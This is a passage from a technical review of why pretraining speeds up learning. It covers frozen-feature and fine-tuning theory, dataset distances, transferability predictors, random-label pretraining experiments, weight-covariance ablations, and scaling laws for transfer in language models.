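No amount of data removes the first term, because the features can't express that part of the target. The second term shrinks quickly, since the readout has only one number to estimate. A network trained from scratch has to estimate d numbers. Its expected error is

1 − r + σ²r/(1 − r) if r < 1

σ²/(r − 1) if r > 1

where r = n/d is the number of examples per dimension. Take θ = 30°, σ = 0.2 and d = 500:

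| Target examples, n | Frozen features | Full fine-tuning | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| 250 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.54 |
| 400 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Frozen features do far better than training from scratch with 50 examples, about equally well with 580, and far worse with 1,000. Without noise, they do worse once r exceeds cos²θ, which here means after 375 examples. These comparisons use the error at the end of training, but that error also limits speed. At 30°, a network with these frozen features cannot reach an error of 0.2 however long it trains.

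Full fine-tuning removes that floor. When there are fewer examples than dimensions, the examples determine the answer in only a fraction r of the directions. In the others, a network trained from scratch outputs zero, while a fine-tuned one goes on giving the source task's answers. The comparison is therefore the same as for the old readout, 2(1 − cos θ) against 1, in the fraction 1 − r of directions that the data leave open. The difference in final error between fine-tuning and training from scratch is

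(1 − r)(1 − 2 cos θ)

This is negative, meaning that fine-tuning gives the lower error, only when the angle is below 60°. With more examples than dimensions, the data fully determine the solution, so the two methods end at the same error. Tahir and colleagues also derived the boundary for a limited, noisy source dataset. Noise in the source labels moves the boundary below 60°, because the solution learned from them is then partly wrong even for the source task.

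One part of their map is a misleading guide to practice. When n is close to d, the network trained from scratch fits the noise so closely that its error grows without limit. Transferring frozen features then gives lower error even at 90°, where the features are useless. In simulations this advantage disappeared when the researchers penalised large weights in the scratch network, so it came from a weak baseline. The same kind of penalty on the transferred readout makes transfer worse, because it shrinks the one feature that helps.

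### Distances between datasets

Tahir and colleagues proved that a smaller distance between two datasets doesn't guarantee better transfer. One of the distances they considered is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easily samples from two distributions can be told apart. If two tasks have the same inputs and the same Gaussian noise with variance σ², and their correct outputs are f(x) and g(x), the divergence is the average of (f − g)² divided by 2σ².

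If g = −αf for some large number α, a network that has learned f already has the only feature it needs for g and must change just one readout weight. But the divergence grows without limit as α grows, so two tasks can be arbitrarily far apart by this measure and still share all their features.

In the angle model, the divergence is just the starting error of the old readout divided by 2σ². With σ = 0.2 it is 25 for unrelated tasks and 50 for the reversed task, so it ranks the pair with identical features as the more distant. Optimal-transport distances, which measure the least effort needed to move one distribution onto another, fail in the same way, since the outputs of g lie ever further from those of f. (The theorem also covers a third distance, the Dudley metric. That part can't hold as stated, because the Dudley metric never exceeds 2, but the argument doesn't need it.)

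The proof rules out a guarantee, but dataset distances may still be useful on average. It also concerns tasks with the same inputs and different answers. In image recognition the inputs usually change too, so the distance between two sets of pictures may help predict whether old features will respond to the new ones.

### Feature overlap in nonlinear networks

In a nonlinear network, no single angle describes how two tasks are related, but feature overlap is still meaningful. Tahir and colleagues built target functions from 100 hidden units that replace negative values with zero, and made each source function by deleting some of those units. The part of the target that the source features can't express takes the place of sin²θ, and it grew steadily as they deleted more units. They had no formula for the error of a network trained from scratch, so they measured it, and it fell roughly as n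 to the power −1.18. They set the two errors equal to predict where frozen features would start to do worse than training from scratch, and the prediction became more accurate as the number of target examples grew.

Further simulations varied how strongly the network learned features on the source task. One setting between lazy training and the extreme case, in which the network discards everything the source task doesn't require, eliminated negative transfer. A network that keeps some features its source task never used can handle a wider range of target tasks.

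Mohamud and Brink's image experiments show that ordinary training does leave such features behind. Each picture showed two digits side by side. The source task was to name the left digit and the target task was to name the right one, and the researchers controlled the correlation between the two labels. When they retrained only the readout, accuracy on the right digit rose steadily with this correlation. Even with no correlation, accuracy was above the 10% expected from guessing, because the network's random initial weights had passed on some information about the right side and training hadn't erased it. In one version, they set all the initial weights from the right side to zero. Training changed those weights slightly, and a new readout still named the right digit about 49% of the time when both digits came from MNIST.

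Retraining the later hidden layers as well as the readout improved accuracy a good deal when the two labels were weakly correlated, and less when they were strongly correlated. Mohamud and Brink therefore suggest that if retraining only the last layers works badly, the tasks probably have little in common. The experiments did not include a network trained from scratch on the right digit, so they show that useful features survive but not that reusing them works better than starting afresh.

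### Training two tasks together

When a network learns both tasks at once, neither task starts from a trained network, and the overlap between them matters in a different way. Lampinen and Ganguli (2018), in *An Analytic Theory of Generalization Dynamics and Transfer Learning*, solved this case for linear networks with a shared hidden layer and separate outputs for each task. They defined the benefit to task A as its test error when trained alone minus its test error when trained with task B, stopping each run at its best point.

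The benefit depends only on the noise level, the strength of each task's signal, and how closely the input features that matter for one task align with those that matter for the other. It does not depend on which outputs those features map to. The input features that a joint network learns are the eigenvectors of WᵀW, where W is a matrix that stacks the weights for task A's outputs above those for task B's. Because the tasks have no outputs in common, the output patterns cancel from this product. A reversed task therefore helps as much as an identical one, as is also true with frozen features.

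Suppose each task depends on one input feature with a signal of strength s, and let q be the cosine of the angle between the two features. The joint network then has two modes:

shared part: s√(1 + q)

difference between the tasks: s√(1 − q)

With s = 3 and q = 0.5, these are about 3.7 and 2.1, compared with a mode strength of 3 for each task alone. Joint training therefore raises the shared part further above the noise and brings the difference between the tasks closer to it. Since learning time in these networks is roughly proportional to 1/s, the shared part should be learned about 1.2 times as fast as either task alone, and the difference should take about 1.4 times as long. Lampinen and Ganguli reported transfer in terms of error, so these learning times are an inference from their formula.

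A weak task gains most from a strong partner. In the main example, a task with a signal of 0.84 is impossible to learn alone because its feature can't be told apart from chance patterns in the noise. A strong task with a similar feature makes the shared direction detectable, and the weak task can use it. The strong task benefits little because its own feature already stands out from the noise. The joint mode also points slightly away from that feature unless the two tasks' features line up almost perfectly, and it picks up some of the weak task's noise. So the stronger a task is, the better aligned its partner must be to help it. But the harm and benefit also shrink as the task gets stronger, and both were small at a signal of 100. Networks with a mildly nonlinear hidden layer and four features per task showed the same pattern.

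### Why closeness has a direction

Transfer can also be asymmetric when tasks are learned one after another. In the angle model each task has one feature, so the overlap is the same in both directions. But suppose the source task needs detectors for strokes and loops, and the target needs only strokes. The source features then cover the whole target, while training in the opposite order would leave the loop detectors still to be learned. A measure of closeness that gives the same number in both directions can't represent this difference. *Quantifying Data Similarity Using Cross Learning* (2025) proposes a symmetric measure of this kind, which tests each task's best predictor on the other task's data and averages the two drops in accuracy. *Model Specific Task Similarity for Vision Language Model Selection via Layer Conductance* (2026) measures how well a source task covers the parts of the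 network that matter most for the target, which gives a different number in each direction.

Transfer between tasks in language models can be stronger in one direction than the other. *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?* (2026) reports that training on one type of knowledge often made another easier to learn, while the reverse order helped much less. Some types benefited little regardless of which type the model learned first.

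Two tasks can share useful features without looking alike to a person. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026) compares source problems on the target's topic with source problems that call for the same approach. The same-topic problems were closer to the targets on every measure of wording tested, with an average similarity to the closest source problem of 0.739, compared with 0.705 for the same-approach problems. Yet the same-approach problems produced more transfer in a comparison of five models, and their lead grew with the amount of source training. Each model was trained only once per condition, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

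*AI Learning and Conceptual Transfer in the Game of Hidden Rules* (2026) is one of the few studies here to measure learning speed directly. The learner must work out an unstated rule, and some rules combine two simpler ones. Learning both component rules first made the compound rule much faster to learn, and learning just one often helped. Learning unrelated rules first usually slowed learning down. The order in which the components were learned also mattered, even though the shared parts were the same, so overlap alone didn't determine the speed.

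Pretraining on a task that seems relevant can sometimes do harm. In *When Known Physics Helps Neural PDE Models* (2026), networks that predict how physical systems evolve were pretrained on related equations, then fine-tuned on 16 simulated runs of Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow. Their error was 0.186, compared with 0.094 for networks trained from scratch. Richer features didn't explain which sources helped. The paper's explanation is that pretraining must leave the weights at a point from which fine-tuning can easily adapt them. The experiments are consistent with this but don't prove it. Shared features aren't strictly necessary for transfer, since *Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks* (2026) describes transfer between sets of random labels.

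### Predicting transfer before training

People choosing among pretrained networks want to predict which will help without fine-tuning them all. Most methods for doing this predict final accuracy, so a good score is only indirect evidence that a network will learn the new task quickly.

The most direct way to judge whether two tasks are close enough is to run the source network on the target task before any further training. De Cillis, Carrassi and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid physics-data-driven modeling for sea ice thermodynamics and transfer learning*, tried this with networks that correct the forecast errors of a sea-ice simulator. They made 30 versions of the simulator by changing two properties of the snow, and trained a network for each. They then fine-tuned four of these networks for each of the other versions, using one year of new data. To predict how well a network would transfer,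 they divided its squared error on the target before fine-tuning by the squared error with no correction.

Fine-tuning beat training from scratch when this ratio was below 1 and lost when it was above 10, with mixed results in between. The researchers compared the methods on two separate data sets, and the same method won on both every time the ratio was below 1, 70% of the time in the middle range, and 97% of the time above 10. They tuned the learning rates for both methods, which makes the comparison fairer than most. De Cillis and colleagues decided against simply comparing the two simulators' settings, because a small change in a setting can greatly change how the ice behaves.

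In the angle model, their ratio is 2(1 − cos θ), so a ratio of 1 corresponds to an angle of 60°, below which full fine-tuning works better. Results above 1 may be mixed because some of the source networks gave wrong answers but had useful features, as in the reversed task. The method also works only if the old outputs are meaningful on the new task, so it can't compare a network trained to read digits with one trained to read letters.

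Older predictors avoid this restriction in different ways. Taskonomy, from 2018, trained networks on a set of visual tasks and measured how well the features learned for each task worked for the others. Task2Vec, from 2019, represents each task as a list of numbers, on the assumption that tasks with similar lists suit similar networks. Both require extra training to relate the tasks. LogME, from 2021, uses only a pretrained network's features for the target examples and their labels, and estimates how well a linear readout of those features could explain the labels. The optimal-transport dataset distance, from 2020, compares the examples and labels of the two datasets, so the proof by Tahir and colleagues applies to it.

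Sorkhei, Matsoukas and colleagues (2025), in *k-NN as a Simple and Effective Estimator of Transferability*, tested 23 predictors, including LogME, in more than 42,000 experiments with four source datasets and 12 targets. They scored each predictor by a rank correlation that is 1 when the predicted order of results is right and −1 when it is reversed, with extra weight on the best performers. No existing predictor worked well in every setting. LogME was among the best at predicting final accuracy when only the style of the pictures changed, and among the worst when only the number of classes changed. The test also included a close relative of yᵀKy, the kernel score described earlier. When only the network design varied, its correlation with final accuracy ranged from 0.74 on aerial photographs to −0.37 on pictures of aircraft.

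The best predictor was one the researchers added themselves. They ran the target's training pictures through the pretrained network, set aside a fifth of them, and classified each of these by a vote among the 200 pictures with the most similar features among the rest. The score was the accuracy of this vote. It measures whether pictures with the same label already have similar features, a property that also makes a kernel learn quickly. It was the only predictor whose average correlation with the results was positive in every kind of comparison. The correlation varied widely between datasets, however. When only the network design varied, the score's correlation with final accuracy was 0.93 on a set of scenes and 0.31 on aerial photographs.

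Sorkhei and colleagues also distinguished a fine-tuned network's accuracy from its gain over a network trained from scratch. On an easy target task, a network can reach high accuracy without gaining anything from pretraining. Distances between sets of pictures predicted the gain fairly well but often ranked final accuracy in the wrong order. This is compatible with Tahir and colleagues' proof, since these distances compare the pictures and ignore the labels. To predict the gain with the neighbour vote, Sorkhei and colleagues compared its score for the pretrained network with its score for a randomly initialised one.

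Much of the earlier evidence for these predictors is weaker than it looks. Singh, Hess and Vanschoren (2025), in *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric*, examined the standard test, in which a predictor ranks 11 pretrained image networks for each of several target datasets. They used one fixed ranking, mostly from largest to smallest, for every target. It scored 0.91 on average, using the same kind of rank correlation, while LogME, the best of the real predictors, scored 0.57. The largest network came first on eight of ten datasets, so the test mainly rewarded spotting large networks. When Singh and colleagues removed the largest models to make the rest closer in size, every predictor fell below 0.6 on all but two datasets. Differences between scores were also hard to interpret. On a set of pet photographs, the same gap in LogME scores could mean a difference in accuracy of 0.5 or 2.5 percentage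 points.

How well the predictors perform also depends on how the network is fine-tuned. In *Feature Space Perturbation* (2025), their average correlation dropped from 0.59 to 0.47 when a different method replaced ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights. Kazemi, Rezvani and Baktashmotlagh (2025) also found in *Benchmarking Transferability* that predictors' performance varied between set-ups.

Predictors that are themselves trained can also fail on target datasets they haven't seen. In *TLDChoiceNet*, Ning and Braza (2026) pretrained a small network on different sets of pictures and fine-tuned it to recognise 22 kinds of plant leaves. A simple comparison of pixel statistics explained 89% of the variation in final accuracy, and a comparison of features from a network trained on ImageNet explained 97%, but both results were for a single target. They also trained a network to predict the accuracy.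 When they gave its first version a target dataset it hadn't seen, some predictions were wrong by as much as 80 percentage points.

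## Where in the trained weights does the speed-up sit?

A pretrained network differs from a freshly initialised one in several ways, any of which could speed up fine-tuning. Its features may suit the new task, its weights are larger, and the weights within a layer are correlated with one another. Researchers separate these effects by removing one difference and checking whether the network still learns faster. The cleanest tests use tasks with nothing meaningful in common, so that any speed-up can't come from one task's answers being useful for the other.

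Random labels make such tasks easy to create. Researchers can assign each photograph in a set to a random class, so that two pictures of dogs may belong to different classes. No rule connects the pictures to their labels, so a network can only memorise them, which large networks do without error. A second random labelling is unrelated to the first, so there is no obvious reason why learning one should help with the other.

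### Random labels speed up later learning

Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, pretrained VGG16, a standard deep image classifier, on 20,000 randomly labelled photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. They then gave the network a new readout and fine-tuned it on 25,000 different CIFAR-10 photographs. It learned these faster than a network trained from scratch, whether the new labels were random or real, but with real labels it ended up less accurate on test photographs than the network trained from scratch.

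The speed-up can't come from answers the network had already learned, because the readout was new, or from memory of particular pictures, because the photographs were different. Maennel and colleagues also removed the effect of larger weights by multiplying each layer's weights by a constant before fine-tuning, which returned their norm (the square root of the sum of their squares) to its initial value. The remaining speed-up must therefore come from some pattern in the hidden layers' weights. Both sets of photographs came from the same collection, so the pattern could still reflect what those photographs have in common.

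In a wider search, the researchers trained more than 3,000 networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and pretraining on random labels often sped up later learning. But in one set of ImageNet experiments, it sped up only ResNet18, a network with shortcut connections that skip layers. ResNet18 was also the only design whose weights they hadn't rescaled, so larger weights may explain its speed-up. The evidence that something besides the size of the weights contributes to the speed-up is therefore stronger on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet.

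### How the first layer picks up the statistics of the images

In VGG16, a convolutional network, each unit in the first layer applies a filter, a small grid of weights, to every patch of the image. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so patches vary a lot in overall brightness and much less in fine checkerboard patterns. The directions in which they vary, from most to least, are the principal components of the patches. Maennel and colleagues proved that training on random labels aligns the first layer's weights with these directions, in the sense that the covariance of the weights has the same axes as the covariance of the patches.

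The proof depends on symmetry. Suppose a patch has only two numbers, x₁ and x₂, which vary independently around zero, x₁ more widely than x₂. If we flip the sign of x₂ in every training example and the sign of the initial weight w₂ in every first-layer unit, the sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is unchanged. The later layers then receive the same values, and training proceeds the same way except that every w₂ keeps the opposite sign. The flipped run is as likely as the original because the data and the initial weights are symmetric around zero and the labels don't depend on the pictures. So for every run that ends with a given value of w₁w₂, an equally likely run ends with −w₁w₂. The average of w₁w₂ is therefore zero, so the weights are uncorrelated along the data's own axes.

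The full proof assumes normally distributed inputs and patches that don't overlap, and it describes an average over many runs. It covers gradient descent with or without momentum. Maennel and colleagues extend it to optimizers such as Adam, which give each weight its own step size, but the extension can't hold in general because these step sizes depend on the pixel coordinates. With real labels the symmetry fails, since flipping part of a picture may change what it shows. In experiments, the first layer still aligned with the data under real labels, probably because a 3-by-3-pixel patch contains almost no information about the picture's class.

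Symmetry determines the axes but not how much the weights vary along each one. In the experiments, the weights' variation along an axis first rose and then fell as the data's variation along that axis increased. The researchers suggest, without proof, that axes with more variation in the data produce larger gradients, but that training limits the largest gradients so that they don't dominate the rest.

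One experiment tested whether alignment causes the speed-up, using a small network with one convolutional layer. The filters the network had learned on random labels were replaced with new ones drawn at random from a normal distribution with the same covariance. The network learned as fast with the new filters as with the original ones, within measurement error.

The researchers also produced a speed-up without pretraining. In a network with three convolutional layers, they built the first layer's filters from the principal components of the photographs, ran the photographs through that layer, and used the principal components of its outputs to build the next. After 100 steps of training on real labels, the network classified 41% of its training pictures correctly, compared with 31% when it started from ordinary random weights. After 1,000 steps the figures were 68% and 58%, though test accuracy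 differed by only 3 points. The constructed filters worked as well as three layers copied from a network trained on random labels.

### When random labels slow later learning

A similar experiment with VGG16 had the opposite result. Maennel and colleagues used 50 random classes for pretraining instead of 5, started with slightly larger weights, and pretrained for 80 epochs instead of 120. This network learned the second set of photographs more slowly than one trained from scratch, whether the labels were real or random.

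The slowdown seems to come from the later layers. Their units output zero whenever their input is negative, and a unit that outputs zero receives no gradient. In the slow network, many of these units had come to respond to only a few pictures. Activity in the later layers dropped abruptly as soon as fine-tuning began and never fully recovered, so the network had fewer working units to learn the new task with. Widening a late layer reduced the harm in a smaller network, which supports this explanation. The first layers of the slow network may well have been aligned with the data, but the damage in the later layers outweighed the benefit.

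### One epoch of pretraining saves one epoch of fine-tuning

In *Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks*, Yu and Guth measured how much training time random labels save. Their network had six convolutional layers and a readout. As it memorised random labels for the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs, its training accuracy rose along an S-shaped curve from 10%, which is chance, to almost 100%. They took the curve's inflection point, t₀, as the training time. This point is about halfway up the curve, so t₀ is the time taken to reach roughly 55% accuracy.

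They pretrained the network on one random labelling, saved copies along the way, and fine-tuned each copy on another random labelling of the same photographs. After a warm-up of about five epochs, each further epoch of pretraining reduced t₀ by about one epoch. This held for four different random labellings. When they pretrained on half of the photographs and fine-tuned on the other half, each epoch of pretraining reduced t₀ by slightly more than one epoch.

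At this rate, each extra epoch of pretraining shortens training on the target by one epoch, so the total training time for a single target stays the same. Pretraining helps as much as the same number of epochs on the target labels would, even though the network hasn't seen those labels yet.

Pretraining sped up later learning even when the pictures were random noise, with each pixel's colour chosen independently. A few epochs of memorising labels for these pictures reduced t₀ sharply, but with longer pretraining the benefit levelled off and then shrank a little. For a range of pretraining lengths, pretraining saved more time than it took, so the network learned the photographs' labels sooner, including pretraining time, than if it had trained on them from the start. Noise contains no edges, textures or objects, so features of this kind can't be necessary for a speed-up.

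These runs transferred the whole network, including the readout, without resetting the size of the weights. The savings therefore include any benefit from larger weights.

### New labels or new images every epoch

Yu and Guth then tested whether the source task has to stay the same from one pretraining epoch to the next. In one test, they gave the photographs new random labels after each epoch. This removed the benefit, and t₀ was consistently later than when training from scratch. In another, they pretrained on pictures of random pixels and replaced the pictures after every epoch. Pretraining accuracy stayed at chance, but the network still learned the photographs' labels faster afterwards. The benefit was weaker than with fixed pictures.

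So a network can gain from pretraining without any visible progress on the source task. Yu and Guth suggest that new labels do harm because they give the same picture different answers in different epochs, which new pictures don't do. But they tested new labels on photographs and new pictures on noise, so the two tests also differ in the type of image. A cleaner comparison would need many new photographs with the same statistics as CIFAR-10.

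### Resetting all but one kind of weight

The network's trainable weights are its convolutional filters, its readout, and its batch normalisation parameters. Batch normalisation rescales each unit's outputs to a standard mean and spread, then applies a trainable scale and shift. Yu and Guth took pretrained networks, kept one kind of weight, reset the others to their initial values, and fine-tuned. They repeated this for the readout and the filters after shrinking the kept weights to their initial norm.

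| Weights kept | Growth in norm, random labels | Growth in norm, random pixels | Speed-up | Speed-up after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | 1.05× | 1.01× | Very little | – |
| Readout | 23.7× | 14.4× | Substantial | None |
| Convolutional filters | 1.14× | 1.19× | Substantial | Almost unchanged for random labels, weaker for random pixels |

The readout helped only through its size, which makes sense because its weights were trained on features that the randomly reset filters no longer compute. Size matters because, as in the two-weight model, the readout's weights multiply the gradient for the features. A readout 24 times as large makes the features change about 24 times as fast at first. This acts like a larger learning rate for the layers below, so someone training from scratch might get the same benefit by raising the learning rate or starting with a larger readout.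 Most practical transfer loses the benefit because a new readout replaces the old one.

The readout grows because classifiers usually train on cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as the network becomes more confident in answers that are already correct. Larger readout weights increase that confidence, so training keeps enlarging them.

By contrast, when the convolutional filters grow, each training step changes them by a smaller proportion. Batch normalisation follows every convolutional layer and cancels any change in its overall scale. If the filters are c times as large, the outputs are the same but the gradients are c times smaller, so the proportional change per step is c² times smaller. Growth of 1.14 times thus reduces it by about 23%. Larger filters are therefore unlikely to have caused the speed-up, and with random labels, rescaling them made almost no difference. The smaller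 steps don't explain why rescaling weakened the speed-up after random pixels, which Yu and Guth attribute partly to the filters' growth.

Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Transfusion*, had already found an effect of weight scale in a practical setting. They fine-tuned ImageNet networks to detect eye disease in about 250,000 photographs of retinas. Pretraining hardly changed the final result: for ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet18, the chance of ranking a diseased eye above a healthy one was 96.7% with pretraining and 96.4% without. But the pretrained network learned faster. The researchers then gave a new network random weights with the same mean and variance in each layer as the pretrained ones, which removed every learned feature. This network also learned much faster than one with standard random weights. The effect was smaller in smaller networks, and they used standard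 training settings without tuning them for each network, so a better learning rate might have reduced the difference.

Raghu and colleagues also shuffled the pretrained weights, which keeps their values but destroys their arrangement. The shuffled network learned about as fast as the one that matched only the mean and variance, so any gain beyond that would have to come from correlations between weights. *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training* (2020) also reports that shuffling a network's weights after the first part of training badly damaged its performance, even when every weight kept its sign.

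### Keeping only the covariance

Rescaling a layer changes one number, its norm, and leaves the relative sizes and correlations of its weights untouched. To test these, Yu and Guth split each layer's weights into parts. Let W be a matrix with one row of incoming weights for each of the layer's n units. It can be written as

W = USVᵀ

where the columns of V are perpendicular directions in the layer's input, S contains the strength of the layer's response to each direction, and U describes how the response is spread over the units. The covariance is

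C = WᵀW/n = VS²Vᵀ/n

Strictly, this is the covariance only if the weights average zero. U cancels out, so either U or the covariance can be replaced while the other is kept.

There is a good reason to expect the covariance to matter. In a linear layer, the similarity between the features of two inputs is

h(x′) · h(x) = x′ᵀWᵀWx = n x′ᵀCx

This similarity is the part of the tangent kernel that remains when the readout is close to zero. The spike that pretraining adds to the kernel of a wide linear network is likewise a change in the weights' covariance. Replacing U in a linear network would therefore leave this part of the kernel unchanged. In a nonlinear network, replacing U changes the features, so the outcome is less certain.

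Replacing U also redistributes a layer's outputs among its units, so the next layer's weights no longer match their inputs. Yu and Guth corrected this with a method from *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* (2023). They found the rotation that best maps the altered layer's outputs onto the original ones and applied it to the next layer's weights. The 2023 paper showed that comparing networks requires such a correction, because the informative directions in their weights differ between random starts but match once the layers are aligned by rotation.

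The speed-up disappeared when Yu and Guth kept U and reset the covariance, but part of it survived when they kept the covariance and reset U. Over roughly the first ten epochs of pretraining, the covariance alone reduced t₀ even faster than the complete filters did. Its benefit then levelled off, while the benefit of the complete filters kept growing. Since U gave no speed-up by itself, the later gains must depend on some joint structure of U and the covariance, which is still unknown.

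The pattern was the same after pretraining on random pixels, which is hard to reconcile with alignment as Maennel and colleagues describe it. Independent pixels vary equally in every direction, so the first layer has no principal components to align with, let alone those of photographs. The useful covariance may be in later layers. Neighbouring patches overlap, so the inputs to those layers are correlated even when the pixels aren't.

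These results come from one network design and one collection of photographs, and the tests measured only how fast the network memorised its training data. Language models contain other kinds of layers, which need separate ablations.

Trockman, Willmott and Kolter (2022) provide a partial check with real labels in *Understanding the Covariance Structure of Convolutional Filters*. They measured the covariance of the filters in trained image networks and drew the initial filters for new networks from it. On CIFAR-10, the new networks learned faster at first than networks with standard random filters, but the lead soon faded. The source network didn't have to be the same size as the new one. For larger filters, covariance from a network with 32 filters per layer gave better results than covariance from one with 256, the number in the new network. The source and new networks were mostly trained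 on the same task, so the results support the role of covariance in fast learning but don't test transfer between different tasks.

### Early and late layers

Researchers looked for transfer in particular layers well before they separated scale from covariance. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues split ImageNet's 1,000 classes at random into two halves and trained an eight-layer network on each. They copied the first n layers of one network, froze them, and trained new layers on top for the other half's classes. As a control, they did the same with layers copied from a network trained on the target classes.

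The first two layers worked almost as well for the other classes as for their own. Accuracy fell when the researchers copied more layers, but in the middle of the network it also fell in the control, because neighbouring layers had adapted to one another and new upper layers couldn't relearn that fit while the lower ones stayed frozen. The drop there is therefore not enough to show that the middle layers were specific to their task. In layers 6 and 7, where the control had almost recovered, most of the loss came from features that suited only the source classes. When the source classes were man-made objects and the target classes natural ones, or the reverse, copying all seven layers reduced accuracy by 25%, compared with 8% for the random split.

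When the copied layers could keep learning, the network's final accuracy was on average 1.6 percentage points higher than that of a network trained only on the target classes. Yosinski and colleagues measured final accuracy, so their results show which features are reusable but not which layers save time.

Raghu and colleagues copied different numbers of layers from an ImageNet network, starting at the bottom, and counted the training steps needed to reach a fixed score on the retina task. Copying the first layer produced the largest gain, and later layers added progressively less. The first layer's filters are mostly striped patterns that respond to edges at particular angles. When the researchers generated such stripes from a formula and scaled them to match the overall size of the learned filters, the network learned just as fast as with the copied layer, so the stripes needn't come from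 pretraining.

A later comparison of weights fits this picture but limits what random labels can explain. In *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, Guth and Ménard (2024) trained networks similar to VGG16 on different sets of photographs, aligned the networks by rotation, and compared their weight covariances. The networks had learned similar directions in many layers, though the similarity faded towards the readout. Networks trained on different random labellings also resembled one another, up to about the fifth layer. But networks trained on random labels shared only the basic spatial patterns of their filters with networks trained on real labels. The similarity in how their layers combined features was about 0.2, where 1 is the most that could be expected.

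This helps to explain why one random labelling prepares a network for another. It also suggests that ordinary transfer between real tasks relies on covariances that random labels don't produce. Guth and Ménard compared weights but didn't measure learning speed, so the link to faster training is an inference. *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (2025) claims more broadly that separately trained networks share a set of directions in their weights, and suggests that this may explain transfer. Some of its experiments don't meet the assumptions its theory requires.

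### Scrambled images and shared basins

Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, altered the target pictures, rather than the weights, to make the learned features useless. They cut each picture into square blocks and shuffled the blocks, shrinking them in stages down to single pixels. As the pictures lost their visual structure, networks trained from scratch learned much more slowly, while networks pretrained on ImageNet hardly slowed down. Pretraining's speed advantage therefore grew, while its advantage in final accuracy shrank on photographs and clip art but not on simple sketches.

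Neyshabur and colleagues attribute the speed-up to low-level statistics, such as the distribution of pixel values, which shuffling preserves. But shuffling the pictures also leaves the scale of the pretrained weights unchanged, so the test can't distinguish the effect of the statistics from the effect of the weight scale. The later results with random pixels show that a network can learn faster even if its source pictures have quite different statistics from the target's.

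To compare where training ends, the researchers also averaged the weights of two trained networks in varying proportions and tested each mixture. If every mixture performs well, the two networks lie in the same basin, a connected region of low loss. Two networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights shared a basin, but two trained from scratch did not, even when they began with identical random weights. On photographs, the fine-tuned pair ended 193 units apart in weight space, while the pair trained from scratch ended 815 apart. Fine-tuning evidently adjusts the pretrained solution instead of finding an unrelated one, but this doesn't show that staying close makes learning faster.

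*What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (2022) also found that pretrained weights stay near their starting values, especially on the tasks where pretraining helps most, and treats this as evidence that the network reuses its features. Small changes in the weights are weak evidence on their own, because Raghu and colleagues found that the lower layers of large networks change little even when training starts from random weights. The link between smaller changes and a larger benefit from pretraining is more convincing.

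Neyshabur and colleagues also fine-tuned copies of the network saved at different stages of pretraining. The gain in speed began to level off after about 10 epochs, while final accuracy on photographs and clip art kept improving until about epoch 60. Most of what makes fine-tuning fast therefore forms early in pretraining.

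## How much training does earlier learning save in language models?

A language model learns to predict the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Researchers often report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always spread its probability evenly over 15 tokens, including the correct one, would have a perplexity of 15. Data for the target task is often scarcer than computing time, so many studies of transfer measure how much data earlier training saves.

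### Effective data transferred

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, trained models to predict Python code, either from scratch or after pretraining on English text. They defined the effective data transferred, D_T, as the extra Python that a model of the same size trained from scratch would need to match the pretrained model's loss. For example, if fine-tuning on 1 million characters gives the same loss as training from scratch on 51 million, D_T is 50 million characters.

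Their measurements fitted a simple law over four orders of magnitude in model size:

D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β

D_F is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning. N is the number of weights, leaving out those that represent the vocabulary and the positions of tokens. For transfer from English to Python, k = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38. For a model with 40 million weights and 300,000 characters of Python,

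D_T = 19,000 × 300,000^0.18 × 40,000,000^0.38 ≈ 142 million characters

This is about 475 times the amount of Python the model trained on. The fit is rough, since the paper's plot of this case shows a ratio of about 1,000.

With ten times as much Python, D_T grows only 1.5-fold, so the ratio falls to about 72. Pretraining therefore multiplies the data by a larger factor when there is less Python. With the same pretraining, a model ten times larger has 2.4 times the D_T. When half of the source data was code in other programming languages, k was 210,000 and α was 0.096. In the worked example, these values give a D_T of about 546 million characters, nearly four times as much as pretraining on English alone.

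The English text may already have contained some Python. To check whether this explained the benefit, Hernandez and colleagues added Python equal to 0.3% of the text, roughly the amount that could have explained how well their larger models predicted Python before any fine-tuning. If hidden Python had been the whole explanation, the effective data should have doubled. It rose 4.5-fold, so they concluded that most of the benefit came from English.

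D_T measures data rather than training time, because every model trained until its loss stopped improving. Fine-tuning took between a fifth and a half as many epochs as training from scratch on the smallest dataset (100,000 tokens), and about as many on large datasets. The saving on the smallest dataset is uncertain because training ended before the learning rate had finished its initial rise.

The law also applies only when target data are scarce, which Hernandez and colleagues define as no more than a tenth of the data a model trained from scratch needs to come within 1% of its best loss. With plentiful data, their small pretrained models ended up worse than ones trained from scratch. They tested only one target, Python, and used settings tuned for training on English from scratch, so the exponents may not carry over to other pairs of tasks.

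A later paper, *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024), estimates the "transfer gap", the most that pretraining could help if source data were unlimited. *Knowledge Transfer Scaling Laws for 3D Medical Imaging* (2026) gives each ordered pair of source and target a coefficient that converts source examples into target examples. With a coefficient of 0.1, a thousand source scans count as a hundred target scans. *Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning* (Shabanzadeh and Wu, 2026) studies when pretraining makes the error fall at a faster rate as data grow, rather than lowering it by a constant factor. Its setting is ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large weights.

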